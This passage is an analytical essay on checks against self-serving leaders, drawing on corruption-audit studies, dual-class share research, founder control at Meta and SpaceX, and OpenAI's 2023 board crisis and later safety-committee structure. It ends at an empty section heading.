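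An 8% reduction leaves most of the corruption in place. Audits could have produced it by helping voters remove bad mayors, by making mayors worry about the next election, or by making them fear other consequences, such as prosecution. Avis and colleagues estimated that fear of consequences outside elections accounted for most of the effect. This estimate depends on a statistical model of how mayors decide, so it is less certain than the 8% figure, which relies on the random selection of municipalities.

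The effect was larger in Indonesia, where the audit was certain. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment on more than 600 village road projects. The government normally audited about 4% of them. Olken raised this to 100% in randomly chosen villages, where officials knew before building started that auditors would come. Independent engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' reported spending. Certain audits reduced the share of money missing by 8 percentage points. This measure cannot separate theft from waste in any one village, but because the villages were chosen randomly, waste should have been about equally common in both groups.

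Olken also tried getting more villagers to monitor the project, which had little effect on average. Their participation reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending. Villagers have an obvious reason to notice if they aren't paid, but everyone would prefer to let someone else check the amount of gravel in a road.

In a later reanalysis, *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that participation did have a large effect in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. They argue that villagers made less effort when they expected the auditors to do the monitoring. A second check may therefore add less protection than it seems to, because each group of checkers may rely on the other.

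### People, incentives or selection

These studies most strongly support changes in incentives and opportunity as the explanation. Because the elections were close, the winners are unlikely to have been greedier to begin with. The studies do not show whether office made the winners greedier or gave them more chances to profit, and both could have happened.

Studies that follow the same person through a change of job have the same limitation. *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* (Chaudhary and Yuan, 2021) tracked senior Indian civil servants before and after transfers to influential ministries. The value of their assets grew at a 10% higher rate after the move. Fixed character alone cannot explain a change in the same person's behaviour, but the new post also brought new opportunities, and governments don't assign such posts at random.

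A good rule can also work by changing who holds office. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019) found in *Financial disclosure and political selection* that after India required candidates to disclose their wealth, the share of sitting members who left rose by 13 percentage points. Those who ran again were more likely to win. Some politicians apparently preferred giving up office to publishing their finances, so the rule may have improved the assembly even if it made no individual member more honest.

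To test whether office changes people, researchers would have to give narrow winners and narrow losers of elections the same decision, with the same rewards and the same chance of discovery. Researchers in Zambia did something similar by having politicians who had narrowly won or lost play games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Holding office strengthened this tendency. But reciprocity supports honest compromise as well as bribery, so the result shows that office can change people, but not that it makes them selfish. A company's board could try a rough version by asking a new chief executive to rule on several invented safety cases, then on disguised versions of them five years later. The answers might reveal a shift, though a leader who recognised the exercise could give whatever answer looked best.

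### From missing money to doubtful launches

When a mayor steals, investigators can look for measurable evidence. An engineer can estimate what a road should have cost, and an auditor can check whether invoiced goods arrived. Self-interest is harder to detect in a chief executive's decision about when to release an AI model whose safety test gave ambiguous results. No engineer can work out the correct release date, and a self-serving executive may sign the same memo as one who weighed the evidence fairly.

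Ferraz and Finan also counted less visible violations, which voters were unlikely to notice without an audit, and found that the prospect of re-election did not reduce them. Self-serving judgement at an AI developer probably resembles these violations more than a missing road, which weakens the case for relying on dismissal. A board that can dismiss the chief executive but sees only the chief executive's summary lacks independent information, much like voters in a town with no radio station.

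Leaders of AI developers are also harder to punish, because a premature launch often breaks no law. If audits reduced corruption in Brazil mainly because officials feared prosecution and similar consequences, an audit without those consequences should achieve less. In Ferraz and Finan's model, a mayor resists temptation when another term is worth more than the bribe, but a single release might bring an AI executive enough money or influence to outweigh the value of keeping the job.

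The Italian researchers still learned a good deal by counting bidders and repeat winners over many auctions, without proving a single bribe. A board could similarly record how often the company launches after ambiguous test results, how many days reviewers get, and whether the company keeps hiring the same outside assessor. Because the board would not have thousands of companies to compare, a worsening record could reflect market pressure as easily as drift, but it would give directors a reason to ask for the raw test results.

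Olken's experiment suggests that a review should be close to certain and that leaders should know about it before they decide. For a developer, that would mean reviewing every major release, including the private use of a new model inside the company, instead of investigating a few decisions afterwards. The reviewer should be someone the leader cannot replace, given what happened to Italy's auction managers. Staff should keep a way to object even when outside auditors are at work, since otherwise they may assume, as the Indonesian villagers seem to have, that the auditors will catch whatever matters.

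The threat of removal can restrain a leader only if the leader believes it could happen and has something to lose by it. The Brazilian mayors who stole less faced voters who could learn what they had done and vote them out. A founder who controls most of a company's votes faces no such election. The founder might still behave well out of conscience, concern for reputation or fear of the law, but would lack the incentive that first-term mayors had and second-term mayors did not.

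## Founders who cannot be outvoted

Dual-class shares let founders keep a majority of the votes after selling most of the company. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that the share of companies going public in the United States with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most of the recent growth is among founder-led technology companies backed by venture capital. Two of them, Meta and SpaceX, now develop advanced AI.

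### How a small stake keeps control

In the earlier example, ten votes per share gave a founder with 10% of the company about 53% of the votes. More generally, if the founder owns a fraction s of the shares and each carries k votes, against one vote for everyone else's, the founder's share of the votes is:

V = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

The voting wedge, V − s, is the founder's share of the votes minus their share of the equity. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder keeps a majority of the votes with any stake above one-eleventh, or about 9%.

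The gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the company can also widen without the founder buying anything. Suppose the founder holds 10% of the shares and early investors hold 20%, all with ten votes each, while the public holds the other 70% with one vote each. The founder then has 27% of the votes. High-vote shares usually turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them, so after the early investors sell, the founder has 53%.

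Economists worry about the wedge because it lets founders control decisions while bearing only a small share of the losses from bad ones. For example, a project might lose the company $100 million but bring the founder prestige worth $15 million to them. A founder with a 10% stake would bear $10 million of the loss and come out ahead. With one vote per share, the founder would need to own about 53% of the company to have the same control, and would bear about $53 million of the loss.

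### What insiders do when the wedge is wide

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) looked for signs of this at American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. In the largest sample, officers and directors together held 67% of the votes on average but only 39% of the economic ownership. The researchers divided the voting share by the ownership share and examined what else changed as this ratio rose. The table shows their estimates for a rise of one standard deviation, roughly 1.5 to 2 depending on the sample.

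| Outcome | Sample | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Value to outside shareholders of an extra $1 of company cash | 503 companies | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's yearly pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million higher |
| Buyer's share return in the five days around an acquisition announcement | 410 deals | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Value to outside shareholders of an extra $1 of capital spending | 427 companies | 27 cents lower |

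The difference in pay is large, since the median chief executive in the sample earned $1.7 million. The cash result is the weakest statistically.

Masulis and colleagues also examined whether companies withdrew from acquisitions that investors disliked. If a buyer's share price falls when it announces an acquisition, investors probably think the deal is a mistake, and managers can still withdraw. Among the quarter of deals that investors liked least, the estimated chance of withdrawal was 9.3% at companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6% at those with the highest. Companies withdrew only 24 of the 434 deals in this analysis, so the estimates are rough. Still, this finding is the closest to the case of the ambiguous safety test, because it concerns whether leaders change course after a warning.

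These patterns could reflect selection, since people who intend to benefit themselves might set up a wide wedge in the first place. The ratio hardly changed from year to year, and Masulis and colleagues found similar results when they used only each company's first recorded ratio. Insiders were therefore unlikely to be adjusting their holdings over time, but the stable ratio also means that the study mostly compares different companies and cannot show any one leader drifting. The researchers acknowledge that something they didn't measure might explain both the wedge and the behaviour.

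Adams and Ferreira also point out that the ratio of insiders' votes to their ownership rises both when insiders gain votes and when they own less of the company. The remedy depends on which of these causes the harm. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, separated the two and found that a company's value rose with insiders' ownership and fell with their voting power. When they tried to test whether these relationships were causal, the voting result mostly lost statistical significance, while the ownership result generally held up. Adams and Ferreira doubt even that test because it relied partly on whether a company was named after a person, which may indicate a founding family that affects value in other ways.

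If a small stake is the main problem, requiring founders to keep more of their shares might protect investors better than taking away votes. But it would do little for the public, because a founder with a larger stake also gains more from a launch that is profitable for the company and dangerous for everyone else.

### Why permanent control is hard to defend

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) tracks how the valuations of dual-class companies change after they list. It matches 563 companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019 to similar companies with a single class, and measures value by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies averaged 3.20 and the others 2.81, a premium of about 14%. The premium disappeared after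 about five years. Seven to nine years after listing, dual-class companies were on average valued lower than their counterparts.

The early premium was concentrated in companies with a founder under 50 who still held a top management post. Value later fell more sharply at companies where the wedge had widened. Leader drift would produce roughly this pattern, but there are other explanations. A founder who was good at starting a company may be less good at running a large one. Or investors may have been so keen on certain companies that the founders could list on any terms they liked, and that enthusiasm later faded. Cremers and colleagues accept that their results also fit this last explanation. The timing is uncertain too, because the discount appeared only after nine years or more in two of their three main robustness tests.

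The law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel had predicted this decline in 2017. As Cremers and colleagues summarise the argument, a founder's vision is worth most when the company is young, and founders tend to sell shares over time, which leaves them with less to lose from bad decisions. Founders also have little reason to give up control once it has stopped being useful. If a founder owns 10% of a $100 billion company, and equal voting would add $5 billion to its value, the founder would gain $500 million from the change. A founder who values control at more than that will keep the structure, and the other shareholders will forgo $4.5 billion.

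Only about 20% of the dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues studied switched to a single class of shares within a decade of listing. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause, under which shareholders other than the controller vote after a fixed number of years on whether to keep the dual-class structure.

Whether dual-class shares keep people in the top job is less clear. Cremers and colleagues found that 88% of founders who were managing a dual-class company when it listed were still managers or directors eight years later, compared with 76% at single-class companies. Adams and Ferreira, whose main sample has 3,290 companies, found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in the job longer. Both findings can be right, because a founder can hand the chief executive's job to someone else and keep a board seat. A change of chief executive at an AI developer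 would therefore reveal little about who makes the final decisions unless the votes also changed hands.

### The case for founder control

Supporters of dual-class shares argue that investors can be impatient. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao in which a founder chooses between two projects. One shows its quality quickly, while the other is more valuable but looks disappointing at first. With ordinary shares, poor early results may cost the founder control, so the founder picks the quick project. Dual-class shares remove that threat. A talented founder can then choose the more valuable project, but an untalented one can use the same protection to avoid hard work.

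A safety pause resembles the slow project. A founder with most of the votes could hold back a model for six months without worrying that investors would replace them. That control would protect the company from market pressure but make it more vulnerable to the founder's drift toward self-interest. Elon Musk has made a similar case for his position at Tesla, which has only one class of shares. According to Adams and Ferreira, he told investors that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" there if shareholder advisers' recommendations could get him ousted.

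Investors have also done well under founder control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The article is about Anthropic, whose co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

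These returns are hard to reconcile with the idea that founders routinely enrich themselves at their investors' expense. But they fit the findings of Cremers and colleagues quite well, because three years falls within the period when dual-class companies were worth more than their counterparts. The returns also don't show that the share structure caused the success, since the most promising companies are best able to insist on that structure. Adams and Ferreira conclude that research has not yet settled whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value.

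Founder control isn't always permanent either. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Other companies had bought about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for similar companies with one class of shares. But the controlling holders sold when the terms suited them, and outside shareholders could not have forced a sale.

All of this research measures outcomes for shareholders, which are a poor guide to harm to the public. Suppose a founder releases a model early, the company earns an extra $5 billion, and a criminal uses the model to do $50 billion of damage that the company never pays for. In a study of share prices, the early release would count as a success, and a delay would count as destroying value. The studies of pay and acquisitions are useful evidence about self-serving behaviour, but a high share price is no evidence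 that a founder is treating outsiders well.

### Mark Zuckerberg at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, has 61% of the votes but owns roughly 13% of the company, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, a responsible-investment network. Under ordinary company law, Meta's board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could use his votes to replace the directors who did so.

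Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 gave a small example of what this means for AI. One shareholder proposal asked the company to report on the risks of its use of data for AI, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Another sought one vote per share, which PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes as a change to phase in over about seven years. The board recommended voting against all the shareholder proposals, and Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reported that they failed.

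Meta (2026) reported that about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were present or represented at the meeting. Each Class B share carries ten votes, so Class B shares accounted for about 66% of the votes at the meeting. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares. With his votes against it, the proposal on AI data would have failed even if every Class A shareholder had supported it.

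Meta doesn't break down voting results by share class, so outsiders cannot see directly how the other shareholders voted. One of the proposals asked it to publish separate results. The AI proposal concerned only a report, so its failure does not show that other shareholders wanted to stop any particular model. At the same meeting, Zuckerberg set out plans for personal AI agents, business agents and AI hardware. Shareholders rarely vote on product plans at any company, but at Meta the other shareholders also could not respond to a bad plan by electing a different board.

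Meta listed in 2012, so it is well past the age at which the average dual-class company studied by Cremers and colleagues traded at a discount. But an average is weak evidence about any one company, and Meta's revenue grew 33% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr.

### Elon Musk at SpaceX

Elon Musk's control of SpaceX is stronger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the company went public in June, said he would hold 82.3% of the votes after the listing if the banks managing the sale bought all the extra shares on offer, which they did. His economic stake is about 42%, according to Adams and Ferreira, so the wedge between his votes and his stake is about 40 points.

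Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Class B holders separately elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds about 94% of that class, counting options. Fortune (2026) reported that overseers of investment funds pointed out in a letter that Musk could lose his position only by voting against himself. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) also objected to the structure.

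About a fifth of the votes in SpaceX come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. In January 2026, the board granted him a billion restricted Class B shares, which he earns in stages if the company reaches set market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. In March, he received another 302 million, which depend on market values and on data centres in space. He can already vote all of these shares. Musk would still have a comfortable majority without them, but they let him sell more of his other shares before losing control.

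The March grant replaced a pay award from xAI, Musk's AI company, which had already dropped its public benefit status. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and the lack of an independent veto mattered more in that merger than in any other AI decision. SpaceX's accounts treat the merger as a deal "between entities under common control" because Musk controlled both companies. Independent directors may have reviewed the terms, but other shareholders could not have outvoted Musk unless the companies had agreed to give them a separate vote.

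The merger had ordinary business reasons. Building AI takes a lot of money, and SpaceX planned to spend part of what it raised from its listing on computers for AI. But a person who controls both sides of a deal can gain by setting a price that favors the company in which he owns the larger share. The merger also placed an AI developer inside a company whose chief executive nobody else can dismiss.

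### The five questions at both companies

At both companies, the founder can choose most or all of the people who would have to check him. Meta's directors could at least dismiss Zuckerberg before he replaced them, which might delay him and would alert the public that something was wrong. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss their founder, and the company doesn't need a majority of independent directors because it uses an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder.

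The company planned a three-person committee on pay and board nominations. Two of the members meet Nasdaq's standard of independence. The third, Antonio Gracias, runs an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI subsidiaries under agreements worth about $20 billion over their lifetimes. Someone with that much business at stake would have a lot to lose by falling out with Musk, though this does not prove bias.

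Directors can ask for information that shareholders never see, but someone must be responsible for asking. SpaceX says its audit committee's main duties are overseeing the accounts, legal compliance and the outside auditors. The list does not include tests of AI models, though the board could add them. The failed proposal at Meta would have given outside shareholders more information about one kind of AI risk.

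At SpaceX, the audit committee has the clearest power to block a decision. Under a policy that the company planned to adopt at its listing, the committee would review deals worth more than $120,000 with directors, executives and large shareholders. It could reject any of them except some types that the policy approves in advance, and members with an interest in a deal could not take part. This could restrain Musk in a future transaction between SpaceX and another of his companies. The policy would not apply to an ordinary model release, which involves no deal with an insider. Meta's shareholders were able to vote on a report about AI data, but not on the company's AI plans.

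SpaceX and Meta differ most in how far outside shareholders can challenge the company. At SpaceX, shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must hold 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. To make most proposals, they must hold the same stake for at least six months and seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. The bylaws send most internal disputes to a Texas business court and rule out juries and class actions. SpaceX acknowledges that courts may not uphold all of these terms. Meta's shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, but they can still bring a proposal to a vote, which forces the company to answer an objection in public.

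These limits apply only to people who sue or vote as shareholders. Regulators and people injured by a product can act regardless of the founder's votes, but an injured person can usually sue only after the harm has happened, and a regulator can stop a release only if a law covers it.

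## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Sam Altman had no block of votes to protect him, and OpenAI's directors could dismiss him as chief executive without investors' approval. Formally, this check was close to ideal, because the independent directors had full legal authority and owned no part of the company. The board dismissed him on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the following Tuesday night, he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

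### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, it added a commercial company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. As TIME explained, the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman had helped design the structure that way.

Six people sat on the board. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority against Altman therefore needed the vote of Brockman or Sutskever.

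Sutskever provided that vote. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. The board had the legal power all along, but its ability to use that power depended on who the directors were.

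Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on OpenAI's board. It could veto major changes such as a merger or a restructuring, according to court documents that GeekWire examined, but it learned of the dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, 16 November, and that night told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman of his dismissal at noon on Friday. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors had also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours.

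On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday, the directors publicly repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise OpenAI. They also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that the company was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

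Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field) reports that Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

The two sides spent Tuesday settling on a new board. Altman sent candidates' names to Nadella and other Microsoft executives, who rejected some of them. The final choices were former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

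### The directors' case and Altman's answer

Most of the evidence about the directors' reasons came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought in 2024 against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Toner testified that no single event led to the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

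The two sides largely agree on the facts of one example, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Altman described the release as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He accepted that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about this particular launch, but the two sides disagree about whether that was a serious failure.

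Sutskever made the broadest accusations. In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with the other people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's view on an internal safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had not known whether Altman supported that review.

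Murati made some of the same complaints under oath. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. But she said her concerns were entirely about management, and she wanted him back.

There is also a dispute over an attempt to remove Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI. Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it at one point. The news report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also describes an allegation that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner gone. If that is true, Altman was trying to influence who would supervise him.

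Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." During the crisis, he texted Murati that he was willing to walk away if that would help.

Even if all the allegations were true, they would be weak evidence of leader drift, because they mostly concern candour and management style and show no clear trend over time. Some directors worried that Altman had not disclosed possible conflicts of interest, and Murati complained in 2022 about a drive to reach $100 million in revenue by any route. But she testified that Altman had told her Microsoft's continued investment depended on that target. That sounds more like market pressure than leader drift, since another chief executive would also have needed Microsoft's money.

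### The review and the trial

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of their findings and said the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and their public statement had given their reasons accurately. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but also that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may have good grounds to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss, so these findings don't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss him. The summary also doesn't reveal whether Altman had misled anyone.

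WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. This finding is compatible with the testimony about safety reviews, because directors can doubt what they hear about safety without believing that a particular product is dangerous. That doubt would matter a great deal if a chief executive had to report an ambiguous weapons test to them.

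The investigation's independence is open to question because Altman and Microsoft had helped choose the two directors who oversaw it. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned Altman beforehand that letting one of them, Summers, decide his future was "too risky", so Altman and Microsoft evidently did not think they could count on Summers. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either director's independence. Publishing the full report would have let outsiders judge for themselves. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report that Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified for Musk's side, said the lack of a public account worried her most.

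Musk v. Altman also left open whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because nobody had asked the court to decide that. Musk claimed that the defendants had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The testimony is still valuable because witnesses gave it under oath and faced hostile questions. The documents are less balanced, since Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his case.

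### Why the legal power failed

The directors relied on Altman for much of what they knew. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them, as Piedmont Exedra reported. To learn more, they turned to executives who worked under him. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

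That secrecy kept the directors from finding out how employees would react, since asking would have risked a leak. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. The secrecy also left the directors no time to prepare Murati, who had less than a day's notice. Over the 14 hours starting Sunday evening, she and Altman exchanged 78 texts, in which she told him what the directors were saying and whom they planned to appoint.

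Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) judged it almost certain to fail without Altman. The independent directors owned no shares, which left them free to dismiss him, but they needed the cooperation of hundreds of employees who stood to lose money if the deal failed.

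Microsoft's offer then made it much safer for employees to threaten to leave. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* describes $2 million in equity over four years as a typical package for an engineer. If Altman returned, the share sale could go ahead, and if he didn't, an engineer with that package could take a job at Microsoft. Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Signing the letter therefore carried little risk whether or not Altman returned, while refusing to sign could mean staying at a company that almost everyone else had left.

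Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it made the threat of a mass departure more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Nadella said he had wanted to stop OpenAI's people from leaving for competitors. Some employees later said their threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff, but the directors could not have found that out without risking the company.

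The number of signatures is also a poor measure of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

The directors might have won over some employees by explaining themselves, but they never published their evidence. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear reasons from them either, and suspected jealousy or poor communication. According to Toner, Murati did not want to remain interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati didn't realize that she could have done much of that herself by telling her team what she had told the directors.

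### Whether the board deserved to lose

On another reading, the directors handled a serious decision badly, and employees and investors were right to reverse it. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named several people the directors might want to question, but he did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. Murati, whose complaints had helped to start the process, testified that nobody could trust the way the directors had carried it out.

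Sutskever recalled that, on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He said Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible in principle, since a nonprofit's directors serve its purpose and need not preserve its business at any cost. But it was unlikely to reassure people who were about to lose their jobs, and Sutskever thought it plainly wrong in the circumstances.

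He also testified that the directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that the others were much more open to it than he was. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner denying that she arranged the call with Anthropic or that the other directors supported a merger.

The criticism of the process is convincing, but it doesn't show that Altman's return was right, because nobody had properly tested the allegations by Tuesday night. Most of the employees who signed the letter had not seen the memo, and WilmerHale started work more than two weeks later. Even with solid proof of misconduct, the board would have faced the same share sale and offer from Microsoft. Better preparation would probably have kept more staff on its side, but it is hard to know whether enough would have stayed.

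### Power on paper and power in use

A board may have the legal right to make a decision but be unable to make it last once the people affected respond. Unlike Zuckerberg, Altman had no votes to use against the directors, but the directors could not make employees work for his successor or stop Microsoft from hiring them.

Some of these weaknesses could be fixed in advance. Directors could have a standing right to question executives and see records without going through the chief executive, so an inquiry would not need to begin in secret. They could commission an outside investigation before a dismissal, keep a successor ready, and publish as much of their reasoning as the law and their witnesses' safety allow. A company could also avoid a large share sale whose success depends on one person. Its partners might agree not to recruit its staff during a leadership dispute, though an investor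 with billions at stake would have little reason to sign.

Such preparation would matter even more in another dispute, because investors have also learned from this one. Days after the dismissal, Nadella said Microsoft would never let itself be surprised like that again, according to GeekWire's *Satya Nadella*. Toner and McCauley concluded that companies' self-regulation would be unenforceable under profit pressure, and that governments had to play an active role.

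OpenAI has since restructured and given a safety committee of its nonprofit board the power to halt a model release. This power should be easier to use than dismissal, because if directors delay one model by a month, employees keep their leader and their shares, and few have a reason to resign. But the directors would still need reliable information about the model, and repeated or lengthy delays could provoke a similar revolt.

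## OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after the board had failed to replace Altman. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee's job includes overseeing major model releases. At first, the board could have abolished the committee on its own. That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and two state attorneys general insisted that the committee stay.

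The attorneys general had a say because they supervise charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed that its commercial arm run itself while the nonprofit gave money to causes such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones.

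### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation owned 26% of the company when the deal closed, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or weaken the Class N rights. The foundation can lose these shares only if it agrees to give them up.

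The foundation can remove directors too, but it shares that power with shareholders. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the deal, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the foundation opposed a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. Investors could therefore punish a director who put safety ahead of profit only if they were nearly unanimous, and they could not choose the replacement.

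The most unusual term in the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires OpenAI Group's directors and the committee to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose. In the case of the ambiguous weapons test, a director could not count the quarter's expected shortfall as a reason to launch.

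The director could still argue that the launch serves the mission because it pays for safety research or keeps a careful company ahead. The clause works better against an open appeal to profit than against a leader's drift toward self-interest, because a leader who has drifted may sincerely believe such arguments.

The mission is also broad. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely" that had appeared in earlier filings. The omission probably doesn't change the directors' duty, because the California agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring did not change. Even with "safely" restored, two honest directors could disagree about whether a given launch benefits humanity.

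The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the foundation's board. It oversees safety and security practices in model development and release. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract gives the committee an approval right over the company's safety and security actions. The chief executive makes the first go/no-go decision under the Preparedness Framework, but the committee can overrule it.

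Neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as safety and security matters. OpenAI calls the arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Not For Private Gain describes it as much better than the December 2024 plan but much weaker than the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business.

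### Who appoints the committee

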